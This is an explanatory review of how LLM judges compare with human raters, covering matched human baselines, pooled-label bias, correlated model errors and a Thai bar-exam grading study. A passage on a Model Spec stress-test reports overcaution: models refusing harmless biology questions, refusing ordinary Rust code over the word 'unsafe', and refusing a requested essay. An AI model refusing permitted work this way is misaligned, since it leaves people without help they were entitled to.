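About three members of the public also rated each response, using a version of the rubric adapted for them. They hardly agreed about endorsement (intraclass correlation 0.08), and their majority vote missed 12 of the 30 instances that both experts marked. This suggests that recognizing endorsement takes skill, so low agreement among untrained raters is poor evidence that the construct is ambiguous. However, both experts came from the same university's counseling program and may have agreed partly because they had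 learned the same outlook.

### A matched human baseline

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, developed a procedure for comparing models and people on equal terms. They applied it to three software engineering benchmarks:

- 1,163 summaries of computer code, each rated by three people
- 400 commit messages, which are programmers' notes about a change to the code, each rated by six people
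- 124 snippets of Java code, each rated for readability by nine computer science students

For each benchmark, they used the scores of the model judge that had done best in the original study.

The first step is to sort the items into strata by how much the human raters agreed. For commit messages, the high-consensus stratum contains messages that all six people scored the same, the partial stratum contains those whose scores differed by one point, and the low stratum contains the rest. The overall coefficient can hide disagreement that is visible within the strata. Krippendorff's alpha for how well the messages explained the reason for a change was a respectable 0.69 overall, but half of the messages were in the low stratum, where alpha was 0.40.

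The second step is to calculate the matched human baseline. He and colleagues hold out each rater in turn and compare that person's scores with the median of the others' scores. They then combine all these comparisons in one alpha. The last column below shows what the Spearman–Brown arithmetic predicts for this baseline from the agreement between humans:

| | Human–human alpha | Model against pooled label | Matched human baseline | Predicted baseline |
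|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Compared with the matched baseline, the models no longer seem to beat people on the last two rows. The predictions are close, although the formula assumes averages instead of medians and ignores differences in strictness. On the code summaries, the model was 0.11 to 0.30 below the matched baseline in all six comparisons, though the 0.12 shortfall on readability was not statistically significant.

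The students' readability ratings had something in common, even though alpha among the nine students was only 0.23. A held-out student's alpha with the median of the other eight was 0.40. By the formula, a perfect predictor of what the students shared would reach about 0.85 against all nine, so a judge could still do much better than an individual student.

### Why models seem to win on disputed items

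The matched baseline still leaves some bias when researchers look only at items on which people disagreed. In the harmfulness table, Raters A and B agree on none of the 32 disputed answers, because an answer counts as disputed only if they disagree on it. A third rater who labels these answers at random always agrees with one of them, and so agrees with each on about half the answers, which makes the third rater look far better than A and B despite having no skill.

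He and colleagues found this effect in the code summaries. On content adequacy, which is how well a summary covers what the code does, the model reached an alpha of 0.45 for the most disputed Java summaries and 0.41 for the most disputed Python summaries, while the matched human baseline was about zero in both. The researchers then put a person in the model's place by holding out one rater, using disagreement between the other two to select the disputed summaries, and scoring the held-out rater like a model. This person "beat" the other two by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead under the same conditions was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30.

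Each commit message had six raters, so three could determine which messages were disputed while the other three provided the human baseline. The results are averages over all 20 ways of choosing the first three. On the disputed messages, GPT-4's apparent lead in judging the explanation of a change shrank from 0.24 in the raw comparison to 0.06 with the matched baseline and 0.03 with these separate panels. GPT-4 still had a small, statistically significant lead of 0.07 when compared with individual raters, but that comparison used the same people to select the messages and to measure human agreement.

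The selection of cases can also favor people. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for building medical AI models, compares a model judge with clinicians on 576 pairs of answers for which all the clinicians had picked the same overall winner. Kappa for which answer better suited the clinical setting was 0.62 between two clinicians and 0.49 between the model and one clinician. Clinicians who agree on the overall winner will probably also agree more than usual on individual criteria, so the selection may account for some of that gap.

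### Human-Ceiling Agreement

Separate results for each stratum are awkward for ranking many judges, so He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement. It requires three distances for each item: the average distance between two humans (C), between the model and a human (D), and between a random score and a human (D₀). The random scores follow the overall frequencies of the human ratings. Each item's weight, w, is D₀ − C, or zero if that is negative. The score is:

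HCA = Σ w(D₀ − D) / Σ w(D₀ − C)

A model that is no closer to people than random scores gets 0, and one that is as close to people as they are to each other gets 1. He and colleagues illustrate the calculation with three items on a 5-point scale, where all five random scores are equally likely:

| Human scores | C | D₀ | Weight | Model's score | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
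| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | Any | Not needed |

The numerator is 2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1 = 2.67 and the denominator is 2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67 = 4.44, so HCA is 0.60.

On the second item, the model is closer to the humans than they are to each other because it chose the most common score. A model that always did this could score above 1, so He and colleagues warn that such a score does not necessarily mean more accurate judgments. Two multi-agent judging methods scored 1.13 and 1.09 on readability, but the students' ratings were only slightly closer to each other than random scores were, so small differences in distance produced large differences in HCA.

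HCA is useful for ranking judges by how well they follow an existing consensus. It doesn't help diagnose disagreement, because it gives little or no weight to the items on which people disagree most.

### Newer models made no consistent difference

If the original judges were too weak, more capable models should agree with people more closely. He and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and the two multi-agent methods, which ran on a smaller model. Each of the five agreed with the pooled labels more closely than the original best judge did in at most four of the nine comparisons. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed more closely than GPT-4 on what a commit message says about the change (0.54 against 0.41), but all three newer models agreed less closely than GPT-4 on why the change was made (0.60 to 0.64 against 0.75).

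Most of the models fell well short of the matched human baseline, but they should have leveled off near it if they had reached the agreement ceiling. They fell short even on items with no human disagreement, so disagreement among the human raters can't explain the gap there. On code summaries to which all three people gave the same score for content adequacy, alpha between the newer judges and the people was only 0.52 to 0.68.

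A lack of general ability is not a convincing explanation either. On the conciseness of Java summaries, GPT-5.5 had an HCA of −0.42, so its scores were further from people's than random scores were. A model that can write complex software can presumably tell whether a summary is wordy. GPT-5.5 more likely judged conciseness by a different standard than the raters did, and they may have shared a convention that the prompt did not mention. In that case, the rubric was underdefined even though the raters agreed. The team could test this by adding a few of the raters' scores to the prompt as examples.

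There are other explanations for the lack of progress. The researchers reused the original studies' prompts, which may suit older models better. Each original judge was also the best of several tested on the same data, so its score probably included some luck. Stronger models released since then may do better.

### The same raters with different rubrics

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, kept the people and the models the same and varied the rubric. Three people and five models rated the same 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The rubrics were task quality, which depends on constraints that raters can check, linguistic acceptability, and hallucinations, meaning made-up content. All the correlations below are between individuals, so pooling does not affect them:

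| Rubric | Two people | A model and one person | Model as a share of the human level | Implied correlation between a model and the shared human signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% | 0.61 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% | 0.40 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% | 0.35 |

The same raters judged the same answers under every rubric, so neither careless people nor generally weak models can explain the differences between rubrics. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the differences to one rubric being verifiable and the other two being subjective, and say that on the subjective ones the models share a standard that people don't. That is plausible for linguistic acceptability. It is less convincing for hallucinations, because an answer usually either contains an invented fact or doesn't. Raters who don't know the subject may miss the invention,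 which would be a rater deficiency.

Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that noisy labels, ambiguous items or the models' familiarity with the material could also explain the pattern. Only one rubric was verifiable, so the contrast could also come from some other feature of that rubric.

At 88% of the human level on task quality, the models also reach only 61% of the best possible correlation. The human level is 0.474, but a perfect predictor of what people have in common would correlate √0.474 = 0.69 with one person.

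This study also clearly illustrates the pooling problem. If Mukherjee and colleagues had compared the models with the mean of all three people, the correlation for task quality would have been 0.519 instead of 0.418, and the models would have seemed to agree with people better than people agreed with each other. The pooling formula predicts this value.

### Has the HealthBench grader reached its ceiling?

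HealthBench's model grader, GPT-4.1, has a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' labels. F1 combines precision (the share of the grader's "met" labels that match a physician's) with recall (the share of physicians' "met" labels that the grader also gives). Macro F1 averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". Borgohain and Mariathas argue that disagreement among physicians mechanically caps the score, so 0.709 probably doesn't reflect a limitation of the model.

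Both model graders agree with physicians more than physicians agree with each other, so agreement among physicians does not cap a model's score. *MeditronFO* reports a macro F1 of 0.672 for physicians scored against their colleagues on the same cases, and 0.698 for another model grader, Gemma-4-31B. The metric uses individual physicians' labels, so pooling does not explain the difference.

We can estimate how high a grader could score by treating every case as having two physicians, with 77% of all labels "met" and a split vote on 22.5% of cases:

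| Grader | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Another physician | 0.68 |
| Perfect grader, if 45% of cases have no right answer and physicians flip coins on them | 0.68 to 0.75 |
| Perfect grader, if every case has a right answer and each physician gets 13% of them wrong | 0.78 |
| A grader that knows both physicians' labels in advance | 0.86 |

The estimate of 0.68 for another physician is close to the reported 0.672, so the simplification seems reasonable. In the second row, the grader scores 0.68 if it also flips a coin on each undecidable case. It scores 0.75 if it marks them all "not met", because that answer happens to suit this metric.

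The disagreement rate alone therefore does not cap the score at 0.709. GPT-4.1 may be close to the ceiling if much of the disagreement comes from criteria with no right answer, but it has clear room for improvement if physicians make mistakes. The F1 score is consistent with both explanations, so Borgohain and Mariathas can't use it to show that the grader is as good as it could be.

Similar F1 scores also don't make two graders interchangeable. *MeditronFO* compares how two such graders, GPT-4.1 and Gemma-4-31B, scored the AI model gpt-oss-120b. On the type of criteria that physicians had labeled, GPT-4.1 gave it 90.6% and Gemma-4-31B gave it 84.2%. On the most difficult conversations, GPT-4.1 gave the lower score, 22.8% compared with 34.4%. The graded answers came from separate runs, but *MeditronFO* attributes the difference to the graders.

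### What each pattern suggests

Once a team has compared people and models on equal terms, it can use the pattern of agreement to decide what to check next:

| Experts with each other | Model with experts | Most natural reading | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The rubric is clear and the model can apply it | They all use the same shortcut, or the items are easy |
| High | Low | The model is a weak rater | The experts share a convention or information that the prompt leaves out |
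| Low | Low | The construct is ambiguous or the items lack information | Both are unskilled, or nearly all items deserve the same score |
| Low | Higher than between experts | The experts are noisy but share a signal that the model follows | The model shares the experts' bias, or a few consistent experts dominate the pooled label |

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example of high agreement among people and lower agreement with models. People and 13 model judges decided whether answers to trivia questions were correct, using a list of accepted answers. On average, each person agreed with the majority of three people on 98.5% of answers, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.96. These figures are slightly inflated because each person's own vote counted toward the majority. Even the best model's chance-corrected agreement was 0.08 lower.

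The prompts came from the human guidelines, so different instructions probably don't explain the disagreement. Many of the judges also rejected some answers that exactly matched an accepted answer, which is clearly a mistake. Those models are long out of date, but the same reasoning applies to new ones.

Low agreement, both among experts and between experts and a model, does not by itself show that the construct is ambiguous. In *MeditronFO*, clinicians comparing the safety of two medical answers had a kappa of 0.31 with each other and 0.20 with the model judge, both the lowest among the five criteria. Safety might be a contested construct, but kappa would also be low if most of the answers contained nothing dangerous. Counting how often the clinicians called the two answers equally safe would help decide between these explanations.

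People are least likely to question results when the experts agree with each other and the model agrees with them. But with the rubric that reduced student engagement to raising hands, a model could match the observers perfectly and miss the same quiet students.

If the model agrees with experts more than they agree with each other, the team should look at the items where its label differs from the experts' pooled label. Experts who have not seen these items could choose between the two labels without knowing which came from the model. If they usually prefer the model's label and can point to something in the item that the first experts missed, the first experts were the weaker raters. If they split evenly and find both labels defensible, better raters are unlikely to settle those items.

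## Comparing models with one another

A team without experts can still compare its model judges with each other, and dozens of models can grade the same items in an afternoon. But agreement between models is harder to interpret than agreement between people, because models learn from much of the same text and tend to make the same mistakes.

### One model, several runs

The simplest comparison is between repeated runs of the same model. Suppose a model marks a borderline answer as harmful on 70% of its runs. Two runs will then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and a single run will match a fixed label at most 70% of the time. A model whose runs often disagree therefore can't agree closely with any other rater.

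Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three models three times each with identical prompts and settings. On MT-Bench, the benchmark of chatbot comparisons, even the most consistent model gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha between human raters was 0.478. If everything stable in a model's verdicts matched what people have in common, one run would agree with one person at about √(the model's alpha with itself × 0.478), treating alpha as a correlation:

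| Model | Alpha with itself | Limit with one person | Actual alpha with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller, distilled version) | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

A perfectly consistent judge would have a limit of 0.69, so inconsistency lowers these models' limits a lot. They also score below their own limits, which means inconsistency isn't their only weakness. Averaging several runs raises the limit. For Qwen 3, averaging three would raise it from 0.52 to 0.62.

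Setting the temperature to zero, which turns off sampling, removes most of this variation. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that it also makes judges less accurate, but their figures hardly support this. When Qwen 3 checked summaries for factual errors, its balanced accuracy was 79.2% without sampling and 79.4% on an average run with it, a difference smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The main loss is the majority vote over three runs, which raised accuracy to 80.6%. Consistency at a fixed setting proves little about a judge's quality, since a judge that marked every answer as harmful would be perfectly consistent.

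Haldar and Hockenmaier ask whether the models are at fault or the tasks are poorly defined. One of their results suggests the models are at fault. All three models contradicted themselves most about fluency when they rated news summaries, but human experts agreed moderately well about the fluency of the same summaries (alpha of 0.59) and less about their relevance (0.40). If fluency were too vague to rate, the experts should have struggled to agree about it too. However, the models' alpha would also be low if they gave nearly every summary the same fluency score.

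A judge can give nearly the same verdicts across identical runs and still change them when someone rephrases the prompt, as the models in Kishore's simulation did. To measure both kinds of variation, a team can write several prompts with the same meaning and run each one several times. Differences between runs of one prompt are sampling noise, and any further differences between prompts come from the wording. A judge is a weak rater if a synonym changes its verdict on a clearly harmless answer, such as a cake recipe. If verdicts change only on borderline answers, the rubric may not specify how to judge them. For example, if replacing "could cause harm" with "is likely to cause harm" moves every model's verdicts in the same direction, the original rubric probably needed a rule about how likely the harm must be.

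### When models share a mistake

The earlier rubric left 20 of the 100 answers open, so competent people agree on about 90. If every model chooses "harmful" whenever the rubric doesn't settle the answer, the models will agree on all 100, and the team would miss the gap in its rubric.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes this problem in general terms. A model given a phrase with several legitimate meanings, such as "hate speech", applies only one of them. If different models apply the same one, their agreement hides the alternatives. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens.

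There is good evidence that models share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions with known answers and counted how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
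| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company shared more mistakes than models from different companies, and more accurate models also shared more mistakes. According to the regression for Helm, two models from different companies would give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if both had average accuracy, and about 74% of the time if both were one standard deviation above average.

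The questions may explain part of this pattern. Accurate models fail mostly on hard questions, which may have a single tempting wrong option. A mistake in the answer key would have the same effect, because good models would all choose the right answer and be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for differences in difficulty and treats all wrong answers alike.

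*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 15 more recent models. On 305 multiple-choice questions, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure seems to be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, so it isn't comparable with the 60% for pairs. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would average 67% on this measure. Still, the shared mistakes clearly made majority voting less accurate. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

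When every model misses a question, the question itself may be at fault. All 15 models missed five of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues suggest a likely cause for each. One question depended on a document missing from the prompt, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed legal doctrine. The correct options for the other two were "both" and "none", which models tend to avoid.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction, and Kohli compared them with the majority label of 100 people. The calculation uses the average correlation between two models' errors, φ:

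effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models with a φ of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 effective votes. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The result barely changed with different prompts or temperatures. The nine models were unanimous on 319 items and matched the human majority on only 290 of them.

Some of these "errors" may reflect a different standard. Kohli deliberately included many items that divided the 100 people, and it is hard to call a label wrong if 40 of them chose it. The models also shared a tendency to choose "contradiction", which accounted for about half of the confusions when all nine missed the majority label. They may have applied strict logic where most people relied on ordinary expectations. Whether the models made errors or used a different standard, the team has fewer independent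 opinions than it thinks. A latent class model, which assumes independent errors, would treat shared errors as evidence of accuracy.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary model judges with a newer type that returns only probabilities and writes no text. Despite the different design, they made similar mistakes. On all seven sets of items with ordered scores, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels:

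| Items | Two judges | A judge and the human label | One person and the others' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by language learners | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single turns of a dialogue | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The last column is a version of the matched human baseline. On the dialogues and long answers, the judges matched the human labels at least as well as another person did, so noise in the labels could explain the gap. The judges did much worse than people only on the essays. Most of the judges also gave lower scores than people did on six of the seven sets. Rao and Callison-Burch say this could result from rating conventions that the rubric left out.

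*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which covers cases from the European Court of Human Rights, concludes that its three model judges were consistent with a pattern that models share, not with human judgment.

### Thai bar-exam essays

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on a rubric with a known gap. Twenty-six models and three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council graded the same 15 essays, five for each of three questions on business law. All graders had the question, the official grading regulation and a reference answer. The examiners worked separately and had not discussed their standards beforehand.

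The regulation combines two judgments, whether the essay reaches the right conclusion and how good its reasoning is. An essay with the right conclusion gets 0–1 points if the reasoning is unusable, 2–5 if there is some usable reasoning, 5–6 if it is acceptable, 7–8 if it is good and 9–10 if it is very good.

On two of the questions, alpha was 0.75 both among the examiners and among the three models that the researchers studied most closely, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. On the remaining question, alpha was −0.34 among the examiners and 0.68 among the models. The examiners' low agreement came from three essays that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, which protects outsiders who deal with a company in good faith. The regulation has no rule for how much this omission matters.

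| Essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Average of the other 12 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 6.3 |

The disagreement seems to come from a gap in the rubric rather than a weak examiner. A's average on the other 12 essays was less than a point below the other examiners' averages, so A was not generally harsh. A also treated the same omission the same way three times, which makes a slip unlikely. The comments on the first essay show that A considered the missing citation decisive, while B and C gave credit for the discussion of good faith even though the essay didn't name the section. The construct may just be underdefined, since one more sentence in the regulation would settle these essays. But nobody asked the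 examiners whether they would accept such a rule.

The models did not divide in the same way. Of the 26, 22 gave the three essays an average of at least 5, within a point of B and C's range. Three had averages between the scores of the two readings. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to A, with scores of 1 and 0.5 on two of the essays, but it gave the third 5.5, and its scores for all 15 essays had a correlation of only 0.22 with A's. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that no model reproduced the minority reading. They point out that teams usually choose the judge that agrees best with a human panel, so they would reject any model that did reproduce it.

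Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of the three models in the middle, but its average of 4.8 on the disputed essays doesn't reflect a compromise between the two readings, because it scored each of the 15 essays either 3.5 or 7.5. The researchers overstate how well all the raters agreed on the other 12 essays. They report that every rater's average fell within the examiners' narrow range, but DeepSeek v3.2 averaged 4.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 7.4. Even similar averages would not show that the raters agreed about particular essays.

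The models' agreement also depended on the documents they shared. Alpha among the three main models fell from 0.77 to 0.57 without the regulation and to 0.47 without the reference answer. Each model gave nearly the same scores when rerun (alphas of 0.88 to 1.00), but this consistency did not reveal the gap in the regulation.

Although the study covers 26 models and 15 essays, the evidence for a missing minority reading comes from only three essays with the same omission and one examiner, A, who took it more seriously than the other two did. With one dissenter out of three, the 95% interval for the share of Thai examiners who would agree with A runs from about 1% to 91%, so A's reading could even be the majority one. The paper's intervals don't include this uncertainty because the researchers resampled the essays but not the examiners.

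The number of models is also misleading. If a third of examiners held A's view and each model were an independent draw from the same population, the chance that none of the 26 would share it is about 1 in 38,000. But Kohli's nine models were worth only about 2.2 independent votes, and if the same were true of these 26, the chance would be about 41%. The comparison is rough because Kohli studied a different task, but it suggests that a few shared habits would be enough to explain why all the models missed A's reading, without assuming a special blindness in models.

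### Disagreement as a sign of unclear rules

Disagreement between models might reveal ambiguity, even if agreement can hide it. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) tested this idea on OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave.

1. The researchers took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They had AI models write more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants an exciting story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson.
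2. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests.
3. Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers to each request, from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favors it), and the researchers used these descriptions to score the models' answers.
4. The disagreement score for a request was the standard deviation of the models' scores, for whichever of the two values divided them more.

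Three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read the specification and judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. Zhang and colleagues call it "frequent non-compliance" when a majority of these evaluators finds a problem with all five answers. This happened in 9.7% of the scenarios where the five models disagreed most and 0.7% of those where they disagreed least.

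They reason that if five very different answers all break the rules, the rules may not allow any good answer. Some of their examples support this. When a user asks for information that could help either a researcher or a criminal, answering may break a safety rule, while refusing may break the rule to assume good intentions.

But a hard request could produce both disagreement and bad answers even if the rules were clear. The results for random samples of 1,000 scenarios make this a serious possibility:

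| Scenarios | At least one of five answers has a problem | All five do | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 23.9% | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% | 5.9% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% | 6.2% |

Violations of every kind were more common in the high-disagreement scenarios. When at least one of the five answers contained a violation, the chance that all five did was only slightly higher in these scenarios than in the others. Disagreement therefore helps find difficult requests, but it doesn't show which of them have no acceptable answer under the specification.

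The evaluators are also models, and one of them, o3, judged its own answers along with those of other models. They agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. The rate of frequent non-compliance in the high-disagreement scenarios depends heavily on how their verdicts are combined, at 9.7% by majority vote but 49.4% if any one evaluator's objection is enough.

Zhang and colleagues treat the evaluators' disagreement as further evidence that the specification is ambiguous. They read the evaluators' explanations and found that most disputes came from different interpretations rather than oversights. In one case, a user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the evaluators disagreed about whether leaving out a well-established theory breaks a rule about factual accuracy. Adding a sentence to the specification could settle that. However, Claude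 4 Sonnet found problems in 48% of the answers and the other two evaluators in about 36%, so part of the disagreement was a difference in strictness. Models can also produce plausible explanations for careless verdicts. No human who knew the specification judged the same answers, so we can't tell how many disputes a competent reader would have resolved.

Models also disagree because they were trained differently. Seven of the 12 models came from companies that don't train on OpenAI's specification, so a disagreement between Claude and GPT is weak evidence about the specification's wording. Even models from one company can differ for reasons that a clearer specification would not fix. Anthropic had added a separate safety filter to Claude 4 Opus, so it refused many harmless biology questions that Claude 4 Sonnet answered. Some larger models refused to write ordinary code in the programming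 language Rust because the request contained the technical term "unsafe".

Checking for disagreement between models can also miss violations of the specification. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the specification models should present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues see a conflict between this rule and the commitment to factual accuracy. Another possibility is that the rule was clear and every model was too cautious.

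The study used the April 2025 version of the Model Spec. OpenAI has since published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), which organizes the guidance around five values and drops much of the detail on style. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgment where instructions run out. The rates above may not hold for the new text. Researchers could test the effect of the wording by giving the same evaluators the same saved answers and changing only the version of the specification they read. If the evaluators agreed more under one version, the wording would be the likely cause, because the models and their training would be identical.

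### Better judges or more similar ones?

If new judges agree with each other more than old ones did, a team may conclude that the old disagreement came from weak raters. But the new judges may simply be more alike. Here are two invented pairs of models that label answers with known labels:

| | Older pair | Newer pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 80% | 90% |
| Both right | 64% | 87% |
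| Both wrong | 4% | 7% |
| Agreement | 68% | 94% |

If the newer models made their mistakes independently, they would agree on 82% of the answers. Better accuracy therefore explains 14 points of the 26-point rise, and the other 12 points come from mistakes that now coincide. The newer models are wrong together more often than the older ones were, even though each makes half as many mistakes.

Kim and colleagues suggest that models are converging in this way, because they found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes. This evidence is indirect, since they compared models of different accuracy rather than successive generations. Manrique and colleagues found that models with similar ability gave similar answers whichever company made them. This is weaker support for convergence than it seems, because two models that each answer about 90% of the same questions correctly must agree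 on at least about 80% of them.

Rao and Callison-Burch have more direct evidence that using better models doesn't remove shared mistakes. They replaced each company's cheaper judge with a more expensive one, and the new judges repeated the same errors. Ability made little difference to how models read the Thai regulation either. Of the eight judges that also took the exam, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 20 out of 30 and Grok 4.1 Fast only 8, but they gave the disputed essays average scores of 6.0 and 6.5.

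A new judge's agreement with people also depends on which people it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated between 0.43 and 0.61 with those of three experts, but only between 0.03 and 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. A judge 64 times larger did not close the gap. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, and the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the judge's did. The two groups were probably rating different things, so a stronger judge could not agree closely with both.

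When there are no known answers, a team can check whether people converge as the models do. If models converge while careful, well-informed people remain divided, the models are probably just becoming more similar to one another. If people also move toward the models' label once they have more time or training, the earlier disagreement was more likely due to weak raters.

### Controls

Using models from different companies is sensible, but it does little to make their errors independent. Kohli's nine judges came from seven families and still provided only about two independent votes. In Kim and colleagues' data, coming from the same company raised the rate of shared wrong answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points. A team would do better to choose judges whose mistakes overlap least.

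To measure that overlap, the team can mix in items with known answers. For the harmfulness ratings, these might be questions about drug doses that a pharmacologist has already checked. Some should be hard enough for good judges to miss, so that there are enough mistakes to compare. If two judges often give the same wrong answer on these items, their agreement on the rest deserves little weight. But because these items all have a right answer, they can't show what the judges do when the rubric leaves a case open.

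For those cases, the team can put rival readings into the prompt. The Thai essays would suit this well. One group of runs would treat a missing decisive citation as making the reasoning unusable, another would treat it as a minor fault, and a third would use the regulation as it stands. If the models give low scores under the strict reading and high scores under the lenient one, and their scores under the unchanged regulation match the lenient group's, their original agreement came from a default reading that one sentence can override. If they can't apply the strict reading even when the prompt states it, they are weak raters. Akarajaradwong and colleagues propose a related test that would put examples of the minority reading in the prompt.

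Models may follow almost any instruction, so the fact that they can follow a reading doesn't make it legitimate. Giving them a deliberately silly rule, such as deducting five points for long sentences, would show how easily the prompt changes their scores. Examiners need to judge whether A's reading is defensible.

Teams should also be careful about rejecting a judge because it disagrees with the rest. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) developed a series of checks for judges of an AI dental hygiene coach. They keep a small local judge if its agreement with two large commercial judges is not detectably different from the agreement between those two. This method can catch broken judges cheaply, but it would also reject a judge that was right when both commercial judges were wrong. DeShong and colleagues warn that judges can agree and still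 be inaccurate, and they plan a final comparison with experts. In their trial, one commercial judge reported invented content in answers where the other four judges found none. That may have been a false alarm, or the other four may have failed to detect a real problem, and a dental hygienist would have to read the answers to find out.
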